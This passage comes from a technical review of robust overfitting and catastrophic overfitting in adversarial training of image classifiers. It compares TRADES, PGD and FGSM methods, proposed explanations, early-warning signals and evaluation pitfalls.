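In ordinary training without noise, the error on every example approaches zero as the weights approach the solution, so the updates shrink and a constant learning rate can work. In adversarial training, the second term remains. If the weights have length 2 and δ is 0.1, a model with perfect clean predictions still has an error of 0.2 on every example, so each random example still moves the weights. Sabelli proves that, for this kind of model with all inputs from one cloud, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the weights with the lowest adversarial risk.

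This may help explain why robust error drops sharply when the learning rate is cut, although deep networks differ from these models in many ways. It can't explain the later rise in error, because every example in Sabelli's analysis is new and the model has no fixed training set to overfit.

### Wider networks and double descent

Robust overfitting seems to conflict with double descent, a well-known finding about ordinary training. As networks get larger, test error first falls, then rises near the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. This is one reason researchers commonly use very large networks and train them for as long as they can. If longer training also makes a network more complex, we might expect it to help for the same reason.

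Rice and colleagues separated the effect of network width from that of training time by adversarially training Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10. As the networks got wider, the final robust error rose and then fell, so double descent occurs in adversarial training. From a width factor of 5 upwards, the final error kept falling. But at every width, the final checkpoint was clearly less robust than the best one.

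| Width factor | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% | 7.0 |

Doubling the width lowered robust test error at both the best and final checkpoints, but reduced the rise between them by only 1.2 points. Greater width and longer training therefore have opposite effects on robust test error, even though both let a network fit its training set more closely. At every width, robust error on the training images was lower at the final checkpoint than at the best one, so the network was still fitting the training set more closely as its robustness on new images declined.

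### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

The same experiments changed how researchers compare training methods. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Its loss has one term for errors on clean images and another for how much the network's output changes under attack. They reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which many saw as a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. It looks like a gain of 8 points over Rice and colleagues' plain run, which ended at 51.4%.

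That comparison is between an early checkpoint and a late one. The TRADES schedule cuts the learning rate at epoch 75, and the public code stops after epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues ran the code for a full 200-epoch schedule, TRADES overfitted too. They then compared both methods on the same Wide ResNet architecture, once with the 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES study and once with their own slightly stronger 10-step version.

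| Checkpoint and attack | Plain PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint, attack from the TRADES study | 42.3% | 44.1% |
| Best checkpoint, Rice and colleagues' attack | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| Final checkpoint, Rice and colleagues' attack | 51.4% | 50.6% |

When both methods are stopped at their best checkpoint, plain PGD training has lower robust error than TRADES under either attack. That error is also below the 43.4% reported in the TRADES paper. When both are trained to the end, TRADES is ahead by 0.8 points. The reported gain of TRADES therefore came from the choice of checkpoint.

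Rice and colleagues extend this conclusion to virtually all the recent improvements on PGD training, but they retrained only one of those methods, TRADES. They also measured robust accuracy only with PGD. A stronger set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, could change a difference of one or two points in either direction.

In the l-infinity runs, Rice and colleagues trained TRADES with two networks and two schedules, and robust error clearly rose in three of the four combinations. The exception was the smaller network, ResNet-18, on TRADES's own 100-epoch schedule. They attribute the lack of overfitting there to the short schedule, which amounts to early stopping, and to the network's limited capacity.

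In all these comparisons, Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its error on the test set, which makes its score slightly too favourable. To check that early stopping works without this advantage, they held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and used them to choose a checkpoint of a ResNet-18. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint of the run. Scores from so few images are too noisy to rank neighbouring checkpoints, but they are good enough to show roughly where robust accuracy peaks.

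### Memorization, hard examples and sharp minima

Most explanations of robust overfitting start from the finite training set. In one version, the network memorizes particular training images and the perturbations around them, and what it memorizes doesn't carry over to new images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as over-memorization, in which a network suddenly becomes highly confident about certain training examples. It reports the same behaviour in ordinary overfitting, in robust overfitting and in the sudden collapse that the next section covers. A training method that hinders over-memorization reduced all three kinds of overfitting across several datasets and architectures. This is good evidence that limiting confidence on training examples helps, but weaker evidence that over-memorization causes the overfitting,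 because many methods that restrain a network would also lower its confidence.

Wrong labels are an obvious thing to memorize, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a bound that shows what fitting them does to the gap between robust training and test loss. They consider regression with squared error. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the outputs, R the average clean training loss, ρ the attack radius, and L the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. Then

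robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√R + L·ρ)²

If σ² = 0.04 and L·ρ = 0.05, the lower bound on the gap is zero when the training loss is 0.0225, 0.0175 when the loss is 0.01, and 0.0375 when the loss is zero. Fitting noisy data more closely therefore forces the gap to widen. But the proof uses only the fact that training loss can fall below σ² and test loss can't. The gap could widen even if test loss stayed the same, so the bound doesn't explain why robustness on new images gets worse.

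Another version of this explanation is that robust accuracy falls because of hard examples, which the network fits last. Adversarial training does leave some examples unfitted, and in Sanyal and colleagues' MNIST experiment nearly all of these had wrong labels. If the easy examples provide most of what generalizes to new images, the late epochs may mainly bend the decision boundary around the hard ones. The natural intervention is to remove or down-weight the hard examples. More and colleagues cite earlier work of this type, which identified the groups of adversarial examples that drive robust overfitting and changed the training to counteract them.

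Hard examples are probably not the whole cause of the fall in robust accuracy. In Donhauser and colleagues' MNIST experiment, early stopping still helped after they removed the digits that were slow to fit. But that task was far simpler than CIFAR-10, where hard examples could matter more.

A third explanation is that training ends in a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Such solutions may depend heavily on details of the training set. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists sharp loss landscapes and the memorization of non-robust examples as the key factors that experiments have identified. It also reports that robust overfitting is partly relieved by weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights during training as the finished network. This offers some support for the explanation, because averaging often leads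 to a flatter region of the loss. Sharpness and memorization may also be two descriptions of one process, since a network that bends its boundary around individual images is likely to have a sharper loss.

### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that the network first learns features that several classes share and later discards them. For example, wheels don't help a network tell automobiles from trucks, but they do separate both from the eight other classes in CIFAR-10, so the network can use them to resist many attacks.

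In their account, the network stops using these features because of the training labels. A truck image is labeled 100% truck, but wheels raise the score for "automobile" as well as "truck", and the loss penalizes the higher "automobile" score. This penalty matters little early in training, when the loss is high and almost any useful feature lowers it. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that belong to only one class.

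To measure the use of shared features, Wei and colleagues attacked the test images and recorded how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributed to the score for the correct class. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight in the output layer. Averaging over the images of class i gives an attribution vector Aᵢ, and the score for the whole network is

CAS = sum over i ≠ j of max( cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), 0 )

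where cos is the cosine similarity. CAS stands for class attribution similarity. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so it can range from 0 to 90.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a training radius of 8/255 was most robust at epoch 108. Its CAS, a measure of similarity between classes, rose until then and afterwards fell from 25.6 to 9.0, which means the average similarity between two classes fell from 0.28 to 0.10.

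| Training radius | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The same decline from the best checkpoint to the last appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with l2 attacks, and in a vision transformer. In standard training, the measure was lower and changed little late in the run.

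However, CAS alone doesn't track robustness. At all three radii in the table, the last checkpoint is more robust than the epoch 10 checkpoint but has a much lower CAS, so other things the network learns in between must outweigh the loss of shared features. CAS therefore supports the explanation only for the decline after the peak, where the evidence is a correlation.

### How the effect depends on the radius

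The explanation also has to account for why robust overfitting is slight at a training radius of 2/255 and grows as the radius increases to 8/255. Wei and colleagues found almost no difference in shared features between the best and last checkpoints at 2/255, and the difference grew with the radius.

Their theoretical model shows why a larger radius could have this effect. It has three classes, one feature exclusive to each class, and one feature for each pair of classes. When a feature is present, its value is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Otherwise it is zero. By symmetry the classifier needs only two weights, w₁ for exclusive features and w₂ for shared ones. The attacker can change every feature by up to ε. Working through the model gives an average attacked margin over the strongest wrong class of

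w₁ · (μ − 2ε) + w₂ · (μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

Training tries to make this margin large while a penalty keeps the weights small. The two types of feature have the same mean, but shared features have a disadvantage of σ/√π because a different one separates the correct class from each wrong class, and the strongest wrong class tends to be the one whose separating feature is weak. Shared features therefore stop being useful at a radius of ε₀ = (μ − σ/√π)/2, while exclusive features remain useful up to μ/2.

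With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold ε₀ is about 0.36. At a radius of 0.4, training sets w₂ to zero. The classifier then ranks the correct class above one given wrong class under attack about 66% of the time, compared with about 71% if it used both types of feature equally. Minimizing the training loss thus discards features that would have made the classifier more robust.

The model describes the weights that training would eventually reach with unlimited data, so it shows a mismatch between the loss and robust accuracy rather than overfitting in the usual sense. It has no training epochs, so the connection to a peak and later fall comes from the experiments and from Wei and colleagues' hypothesis about the two stages of training. They also expect the network to memorize training examples in the later stage, so their explanation adds to the one based on memorization.

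Beyond 8/255, robust overfitting becomes milder again in absolute terms, but it hardly weakens relative to peak robust accuracy. As the radius grows, the fall in robust accuracy shrinks from 5.3 points to 4.6 and then 3.2, but the peak is also lower, so the fall is 11%, 12% and 10% of the peak. Wei and colleagues explain the milder overfitting by the smaller number of shared features that the network learns in the first place, which leaves fewer to forget. The table is consistent with this, since the fall in CAS also shrinks, from 16.6 to 10.2 and then 9.1.

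### Soft labels and the role of later layers

Experiments with knowledge distillation, in which a second network, the teacher, supplies part of the training target, support the shared-feature explanation. For a picture of a truck, the teacher might give a probability of 0.8 to "truck" and 0.15 to "automobile". Training on this soft label does not push the score for "automobile" as low as possible, so the network is less likely to ignore shared features such as wheels. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which soft labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. In their own run with distillation, the best and last checkpoints used shared features to a similar degree. This is consistent with their theoretical model, in which softer labels raise the radius at which the classifier drops the shared features.

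Distillation changes how the network uses shared features, but its soft labels also stop the network from becoming extremely confident, so the same result would support the memorization explanation too. A more specific test would keep the ordinary labels and add a reward for similar attribution vectors between related classes. If robust accuracy then stopped falling while confidence on the training images kept rising, shared features would be the better explanation. Another useful test would soften the labels with random wrong classes instead of related ones, which should limit confidence without protecting features such as wheels.

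The overfitting may also be concentrated in certain layers, most plausibly the later ones, which combine features into scores for each class. CAS can't show which layers are responsible because it multiplies the activations of the last hidden layer by the weights of the output layer, and a change in either would lower it. A direct test would be to restore only the later layers of the final network to their weights at the best checkpoint. Yang, Shi and colleagues did something similar in standard training when they reset the first layers to an earlier state. If the later layers were responsible, restoring them should recover most of the lost robustness, and restoring only the earlier layers should recover little. Layers from different checkpoints may not work well together, so both versions would need brief further training. A positive result would show where the overfitting happens but not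 whether memorization or the loss of shared features causes it.

### Penalties, augmentation and more data

Rice and colleagues tested five other remedies on a ResNet-18 and chose the best setting for each. Two penalised the size of the weights. Two augmented the data, cutout by blanking out a square of each training image and mixup by blending pairs of images and their labels. The fifth added unlabelled photographs.

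| Remedy | Robust error, best | Robust error, final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| l1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| l2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% or 51.4% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabelled data | 40.2% | 47.1% |

None of these methods had a lower final error than early stopping alone. The penalties and augmentations also hardly improved the best checkpoint, so combining them with early stopping helped little. Strong weight penalties made training and test performance almost identical, but the final robust error was worse. Mixup came closest to preventing the overfitting, since robust test error kept falling, though noisily, but the error still ended higher than with early stopping.

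The l2 penalty has two final values because the study's tables are inconsistent. The main table gives a final error of 55.2% and mistakenly repeats 55.2 as the difference from the best checkpoint, which should be 8.8. The conference version by Rice and colleagues has the same mistake. An appendix table gives a final error of 51.4%, which would make the difference 5.0, but still lists it as 8.8. The l2 penalty is described in the text as the best of the weight penalties, which is true only if its final error is 51.4%, since the l1 penalty reached 53.0%. Early stopping does better than the l2 penalty with either value.

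Extra data had the largest effect on peak robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues filled half of every batch with images from a set of 500,000 additional photographs labelled by a normally trained classifier. The best robust error fell by 6.5 points, from 46.7% to 40.2%. The final error averaged 47.1%, about the same as with early stopping alone. Unlike in the other runs, robust error didn't rise steadily but swung over a range of almost 10 points, even after training error had levelled off. The choice of checkpoint therefore still mattered a great deal, and part of the best score may be due to chance. The lack of a steady rise fits the explanations based on memorization, because a much larger training set is harder to memorize. It is also compatible with Wei and colleagues' explanation, in which the network starts to lose shared features only when the training loss is low.

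Artificially generated images can serve the same purpose. Wei and colleagues say that such images tend to improve robustness but require far more data and computation. They suggest considering the relationships between classes when choosing the images, which might achieve the same gain with fewer of them.

Robust overfitting remains a practical problem. In 2025, Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a set of tricks that had become standard, and its robust accuracy still fell 5.3 points from its peak. In May 2026, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* still called robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training and described early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. The paper adds that large, carefully designed networks typically reach much higher robust accuracy than compact ones under the same training. This is why some researchers now train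 a large robust network and then use it as the teacher for a smaller one.

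## Single-step adversarial training: robustness collapses within an epoch

A network trained with single-step FGSM attacks can lose nearly all its robustness in less than one epoch, whereas robust accuracy under multi-step adversarial training declines over dozens of epochs. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter described this failure in 2020 and called it catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy under FGSM holds up, and often rises, while its accuracy under the multi-step attack PGD falls to almost zero. Researchers have worked hard to prevent the collapse because FGSM training takes a fraction of the compute that PGD training does.

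### How a network defeats the full step

Adversarial training aims to lower the loss at the worst point within the radius. FGSM uses only one point, at the end of a full-length step, so the training loss doesn't depend on the points in between. A network can therefore lower its training loss even if the loss partway along the step stays high.

In an invented one-dimensional example, t is the share of the full step that the attacker takes, so t = 1 is a perturbation of 8/255 and t = 0.5 is 4/255. The logit margin z is positive when the network's answer is correct. Before the collapse, z = 2 − 3t, and after it, z = 3 − 16t + 16t². The drawing shows the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), with one mark for each 0.1.

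```
Share of step   Before collapse         After collapse
  0%            0.13 #                  0.05
 25%            0.25 ###                0.69 #######
 50%            0.47 #####              1.31 #############
 75%            0.83 ########           0.69 #######
100%            1.31 #############      0.05
```

Before the collapse, the loss rises along the whole FGSM step, and the full step changes the predicted label. After the collapse, the margin is 3 at both ends of the step but −1 in the middle, so the network misclassifies the image after a half step but classifies it correctly after a full step. FGSM follows the gradient at the clean image, which still points toward higher loss, but its single full step goes past the point where the loss peaks. PGD with steps of 2/255 moves a quarter of that distance at a time, so it reaches the peak after two steps and stays there.

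This change looks like progress during FGSM training, because the loss on FGSM examples has fallen from 1.31 to 0.05. Further FGSM training also can't undo the damage, because the full-step examples are now as easy as the clean images, so the network is in effect training on clean data. Vivek and Babu saw an extreme form of this on MNIST, where FGSM perturbations began to lower the loss.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern in a real network after collapse. Its accuracy dropped sharply at an FGSM step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training on large perturbations that vary too little in size and direction.

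### The collapse measured by batch

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, examined the collapse within an epoch. They trained a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. Robustness collapsed at around epoch 13, long before the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. They then resumed training from the epoch 12 checkpoint for four more epochs of 196 batches each, testing the network batch by batch.

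They also ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The length of that perturbation is an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

| Batches | PGD-10 accuracy | FGSM steps of different lengths | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | Holds | Longer steps do more damage | |
| 140–392 | Falls to zero | Accuracy rises to about the same level at every length | DeepFool distance shrinks |
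| 392–784 | Stays at zero | Short steps become the most damaging | Input gradients grow quickly |

The half-step example describes only the last stage of the collapse. While robustness was disappearing, at batches 240 and 360, cross-sections around one image showed that no step along the FGSM direction changed the model's prediction. PGD still succeeded, presumably because it recomputes the direction after every step. The region close to the image where smaller steps fool the model formed later, and accuracy was then lowest at about 20% of the full step, or 1.6/255.

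Tests at the end of each epoch would have taken place at batches 196, 392, 588 and 784. Only the first falls during the decline, and PGD-10 accuracy is already zero by the second. These tests would reveal the collapse, since the network didn't recover, but they would miss when it began and most of the stage in which FGSM steps of every length were harmless. Someone looking at the later checkpoints could easily conclude that the hill in the loss caused the collapse.

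A second experiment is also evidence against that conclusion. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on a single-step version of DeepFool, which adjusts the length of its perturbation to each image. PGD-10 accuracy started to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero at around epoch 65. Longer perturbations always did more damage to this network than shorter ones, and the attack failed because its perturbations had become too short. Collapse therefore requires the training attack to stop working, but a network that withstands the full step and is fooled by half of it is only one way this can happen. The decline can also take many epochs.

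The fall was even steeper in Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, where the PGD-10 accuracy of a ResNet18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 dropped from 45% to 0.5% between two epochs. Pan saved checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the steep part of the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Of the validation images that were robust at first, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, and these images tended to have smaller logit margins from the start.

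### Which curves give warning

Most of the usual curves either look normal or change only once the collapse has begun. The figures below are from Pan's experiments unless the table names another source.

| Measurement | During the collapse | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Rises from 73% to 80% | None |
| FGSM accuracy | Rises on training and test images (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli) | None |
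| PGD-10 accuracy | Falls from 44% to 11% within 100 batches | None at one test per epoch |
| PGD accuracy with only three steps | Rises to 86% | None |
| FGSM accuracy minus PGD-10 accuracy | Widens | Unreliable, since healthy runs also have gaps of 15 points |
| Agreement between FGSM and PGD directions | Cosine similarity falls to about zero | Falls over the preceding 200–300 batches |

The training-validation gap doesn't help detect the collapse either. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli stress that the network overfits to a weak attack, not to its training images. FGSM accuracy rises on both the training and test sets, while PGD accuracy falls on both. If both PGD accuracies reach zero, the gap between them is zero, which is smaller than in a network that hasn't collapsed. In robust overfitting, by contrast, this gap widens.

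Pan found that the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD gradient directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 before PGD-10 accuracy dropped, which makes it a useful warning of the collapse. An epoch had about 383 batches, so the entire fall in similarity could occur between two end-of-epoch tests.

Teymourian and colleagues found a signal that takes less computation to track. PertAlign is the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at the start and end of the attack step. In the one-dimensional example, these gradients point the same way before the collapse and opposite ways after it. Training already computes nearly everything PertAlign needs, so tracking it adds almost no computation. In one run, it began to drop at batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated at around batch 3,825. That gap of about 50 batches is long enough for an automatic response but far too short for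 a person watching the curves to react.

### Why training doesn't bring robustness back

Pan looked for the cause in the path of the weights. Alongside the ordinary weights, he saved an exponential moving average, which after each batch keeps 99.95% of its old value and adds 0.05% of the new weights. This average kept its PGD-10 accuracy at 44–46% throughout the period in which the ordinary weights collapsed. He then tested networks between the two:

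w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average, w the ordinary weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. Along the paths to collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level. Training therefore gains almost nothing by moving back towards the robust weights.

This explains why the network doesn't recover, but it is a weaker explanation of why the collapse begins. Pan suggests that random gradient noise moves the weights in directions that hardly affect the loss, and that averaging the weights cancels the noise. But he also reports that in plain FGSM training the weights keep drifting in one direction and eventually pull the average with them. So the noise explanation doesn't fit plain FGSM training, which is where he measured the flat path.

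### Over-memorization and rival explanations

The last section's over-memorization account of robust overfitting also applies to catastrophic overfitting. In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and Yu (2023) observed that when a network over-memorizes an adversarial example, it also tends to become highly confident about the corresponding clean image, so its confidence on clean images is enough to identify which adversarial examples it has over-memorized.

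The proposed remedy, Distraction Over-Memorization, either removes the high-confidence images from training or alters them with data augmentation. Removing images changes the opportunity to memorize, but it also changes the mix of easy and hard examples, so the method's success doesn't establish over-memorization as the cause.

Memorization is also more weakly linked to catastrophic overfitting than to ordinary and robust overfitting. A network that memorizes individual training images should do better on those images than on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, however, the resistance to FGSM carries over to test images, so the network must have learned something general about the attack. "Memorization" would have to mean learning the pattern of the perturbation rather than particular images.

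In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each CIFAR-10 batch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled the perturbation radius to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the larger perturbations on high-confidence images, but collapse was more likely when they were applied to low-confidence images, most of which were misclassified. This fits Pan's finding that images with small margins fail first. It doesn't directly contradict Lin and colleagues, because strengthening the attack on an image is different from removing the image. A fairer comparison would remove equal numbers of high-confidence, low-confidence and randomly chosen images. Over-memorization predicts that removing the high-confidence images would help most.

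Other explanations focus on the perturbation. Lin's 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, also attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let a network resist the training attack without becoming robust. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data and the network learns to respond to it. FGSM computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can contain a clue to that label. This would explain why FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy and why the shortcut works on new images.

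### What prevention costs in 2026

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods under the same conditions, including 100 epochs of training. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, plus Pan's later method. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 minutes |
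| FGSM from a random starting point | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 minutes |
| ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 49 minutes |
| LIET, which removes label information | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 minutes |
| NuAT, which penalizes differences between clean and attacked outputs | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 minutes |
| Pan's method | 50.45% ± 0.20 | 63 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 minutes |

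The best single-step methods come within half a point of multi-step training in about half the time or less. But the table understates how often collapse occurs, because Pan and Yao averaged the weights and kept the checkpoint with the best validation PGD-10 accuracy. Plain FGSM therefore scores a steady 37%, although its unaveraged weights lost almost all their robustness in Pan's run. Two ELLE runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce the reported mean and spread.

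Pan's method trains with a loss that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close together, and it resets the weights to their moving average if validation PGD-10 accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best value. Almost all of the extra training time comes from computing the loss rather than from the reset. The timing of the reset is critical. With a threshold of 10 points, the same run reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

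The four successful runs with the guard are weak evidence that it works. Two of the four random seeds collapsed without the guard, but only one of those two triggered a reset when it was on, so the guard can't have prevented the other collapse. Pan notes that even adding measurements can change which seeds collapse, and that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The guard also can't fix plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34%.

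SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, changes the length of the step. Let g be the loss gradient at the start of the step, p the sign of each of its components, and g′ the gradient at the end. The maximum step length is

α* = min( 16/255, 0.02 / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁) )

for a radius of 8/255, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the loss is linear, the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ is 1 and the program uses the full 16/255. In the one-dimensional example after collapse, the ratio is −1, so the maximum falls to 0.01, or about 2.6/255, which lands on the near side of the hill. SORA uses a running average of the ratio from earlier batches and draws a random step length up to α* for each colour value. This adds very little computation.

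SORA's benefit depends on the dataset. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier methods, N-FGSM and AAER, scored about 1.9%. On CIFAR-10, the maximum step stayed at its upper limit after a few early batches, so adapting it can't have contributed much.

Zhao and colleagues vary the perturbation radius from image to image, from about 4/255 for low-confidence images to 12/255 for high-confidence ones. Their method reached 60.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 but only 48.08% under AutoAttack, slightly less than the 48.60% that the older FGSM-PGI method reached in the same comparison. The large difference between the PGD-10 and AutoAttack results suggests that some of the gain under PGD comes from gradient masking.

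### Longer training schedules

Pan's runs lasted 100 epochs and Zhao and colleagues' lasted 110, so their results don't show whether these methods would still avoid collapse in much longer training. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues' final checkpoint had 48.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost as high as their best checkpoint. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack fell only slightly, from 16.85% to 15.94%.

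Weight averaging can also delay a collapse until after a short run has ended. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged weights either did not collapse or collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the ordinary weights. Pan's guard is also limited to five resets. In one control run, robustness collapsed five times in 31 epochs, and the network finished with 7.54% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Older single-step methods have trained for 200 epochs without collapsing under some settings. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that FGSM with a random start avoided collapse at 8/255 but failed at larger radii. When they stopped clipping the combined perturbation back to the radius, the method worked up to 11/255, and accuracy at 8/255 under a 50-step PGD attack rose from 43.57% to 47.56%. Robust accuracy can also decline slowly over a long run without collapsing, as it did in Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch FGSM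 training.

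## What the cases share, and how endpoint comparisons mislead

Results from the six groups of experiments seem to conflict on whether further training makes a network more or less robust. Much of the conflict disappears when we compare only experiments with the same training objective, stage of training and type of attack. Many studies also test just one or two checkpoints per run, and such endpoint comparisons can lead to the wrong conclusion even if every measurement is accurate.

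### The six cases side by side

In the table, "clean gap" means the training-validation gap on unperturbed inputs, and "robust gap" means the same difference under attack.

| Case | Training objective | How overfitting arose | Attack | Length of training | Gap | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, normal and overfitted | Standard | Higher learning rate | Transferred from one checkpoint | 35 epochs | Clean gap widens in overfitted runs | Reported as higher with overfitting |
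| Sanyal and colleagues, noisy labels | Standard | Fitting wrong labels | Fresh | Until the network fits the training set | Clean gap can stay small | Falls |
| Ennadir and colleagues, citation graphs | Standard | Not deliberate | Not stated | Past the plateau in clean accuracy | Not reported | Peaks, then falls |
| Humayun and colleagues, delayed robustness | Standard | Training long after the fit | Fresh | Up to 200,000 steps | Clean gap nearly constant | Rises late |
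| Rice and colleagues, robust overfitting | Multi-step adversarial | Fitting a finite training set | Fresh | 200 epochs | Robust gap widens | Peaks, then falls |
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, catastrophic overfitting | Single-step adversarial | Fitting the training attack | Fresh | Collapse at about epoch 13 of 200 | Robust gap closes | Falls to zero |

The clean gap poorly predicts robust accuracy in all of these cases, and Sanyal and colleagues prove that it can be completely uninformative. In their example, inputs lie on a number line, the correct label follows an arithmetic rule, and some training labels are wrong. One type of classifier can learn the rule but can't fit the wrong labels, and it makes no errors on new inputs, with or without an attack. A second type can fit every training label and still make no errors on new clean inputs, so its clean gap is zero, but its adversarial error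 is at least 10% at any attack radius.

It isn't yet clear that the LeNet and noisy-label results conflict. Overfitting appeared to help in one case and hurt in the other, but the main LeNet result rests on reused adversarial examples. Even two experiments with the same share of wrong labels may not be comparable, because *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* shows that the same noise can be much more harmful with some types of model than with others.

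Long training improved robustness in the study by Humayun and colleagues and reduced it in the one by Rice and colleagues. The longest run in each study lasted about 200,000 steps, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. The training objectives did differ, and a network trained only on clean images starts with almost no robustness to lose. The early peak on citation graphs and the late rise on images could be parts of one curve that rises, falls and rises again, but none of these studies followed a single network through all three stages.

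Two long runs of standard training on CIFAR-10 come closest to a real contradiction. Humayun and colleagues' ResNet18 became more robust, while Walker and colleagues' convolutional network became less robust. The runs differ in architecture, amount of data, weight decay, attack and radius, and any of these could explain the opposite results.

### A peak between the two points

In Wei and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 36.9% at epoch 10, 47.8% at its peak and 42.5% at the end. Someone who tested only epoch 10 and the last epoch would find a gain of 5.6 points and might recommend training for longer, even though robust accuracy had fallen 5.3 points from its peak.

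Testing only the final checkpoint can even hide that a network had some robustness earlier in training. *Fast is better than free* (2020), the paper that named catastrophic overfitting, reports that FGSM training with steps longer than 11/255 ended at 0% robust accuracy. All of these step sizes look equally bad at the final checkpoint, but the networks kept some robustness when the experimenters stopped each run before its collapse.

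Running PGD on a small batch of training images revealed the collapse. The same check would miss robust overfitting, because robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising while it happens.

### Two methods whose curves cross

Suppose method A peaks at 55% robust accuracy and ends at 47%, while method B peaks at 53% and ends at 50%. A is 2 points better at the peak, and B is 3 points better at the end. Comparing B's best checkpoint with A's final one makes B seem 6 points better. The early comparison between TRADES and plain PGD training mismatched checkpoints in this way.

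A few epochs can be enough to change how methods rank. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Head Adversarial Training*, trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Its best checkpoint had 55.88% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, but 15 epochs later that accuracy had dropped by more than 2 points, a loss at least as large as many published improvements.

The two checkpoints also differed in ways that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. For the same image, PGD produced noticeably different perturbations at epochs 76 and 91, and a perturbation that fooled one checkpoint didn't necessarily cause the same error in the other. Jiang and colleagues then built a network with two output branches, one from the best checkpoint and one from an overfitted later stage. It was up to 2.01 points more accurate than TRADES under PGD and 1.19 points under AutoAttack. The later stage may have been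 robust on some images where the best checkpoint failed, but the gain may also have come from the combined network's extra training and nearly doubled number of weights.

### Equal epochs at unequal stages of fitting

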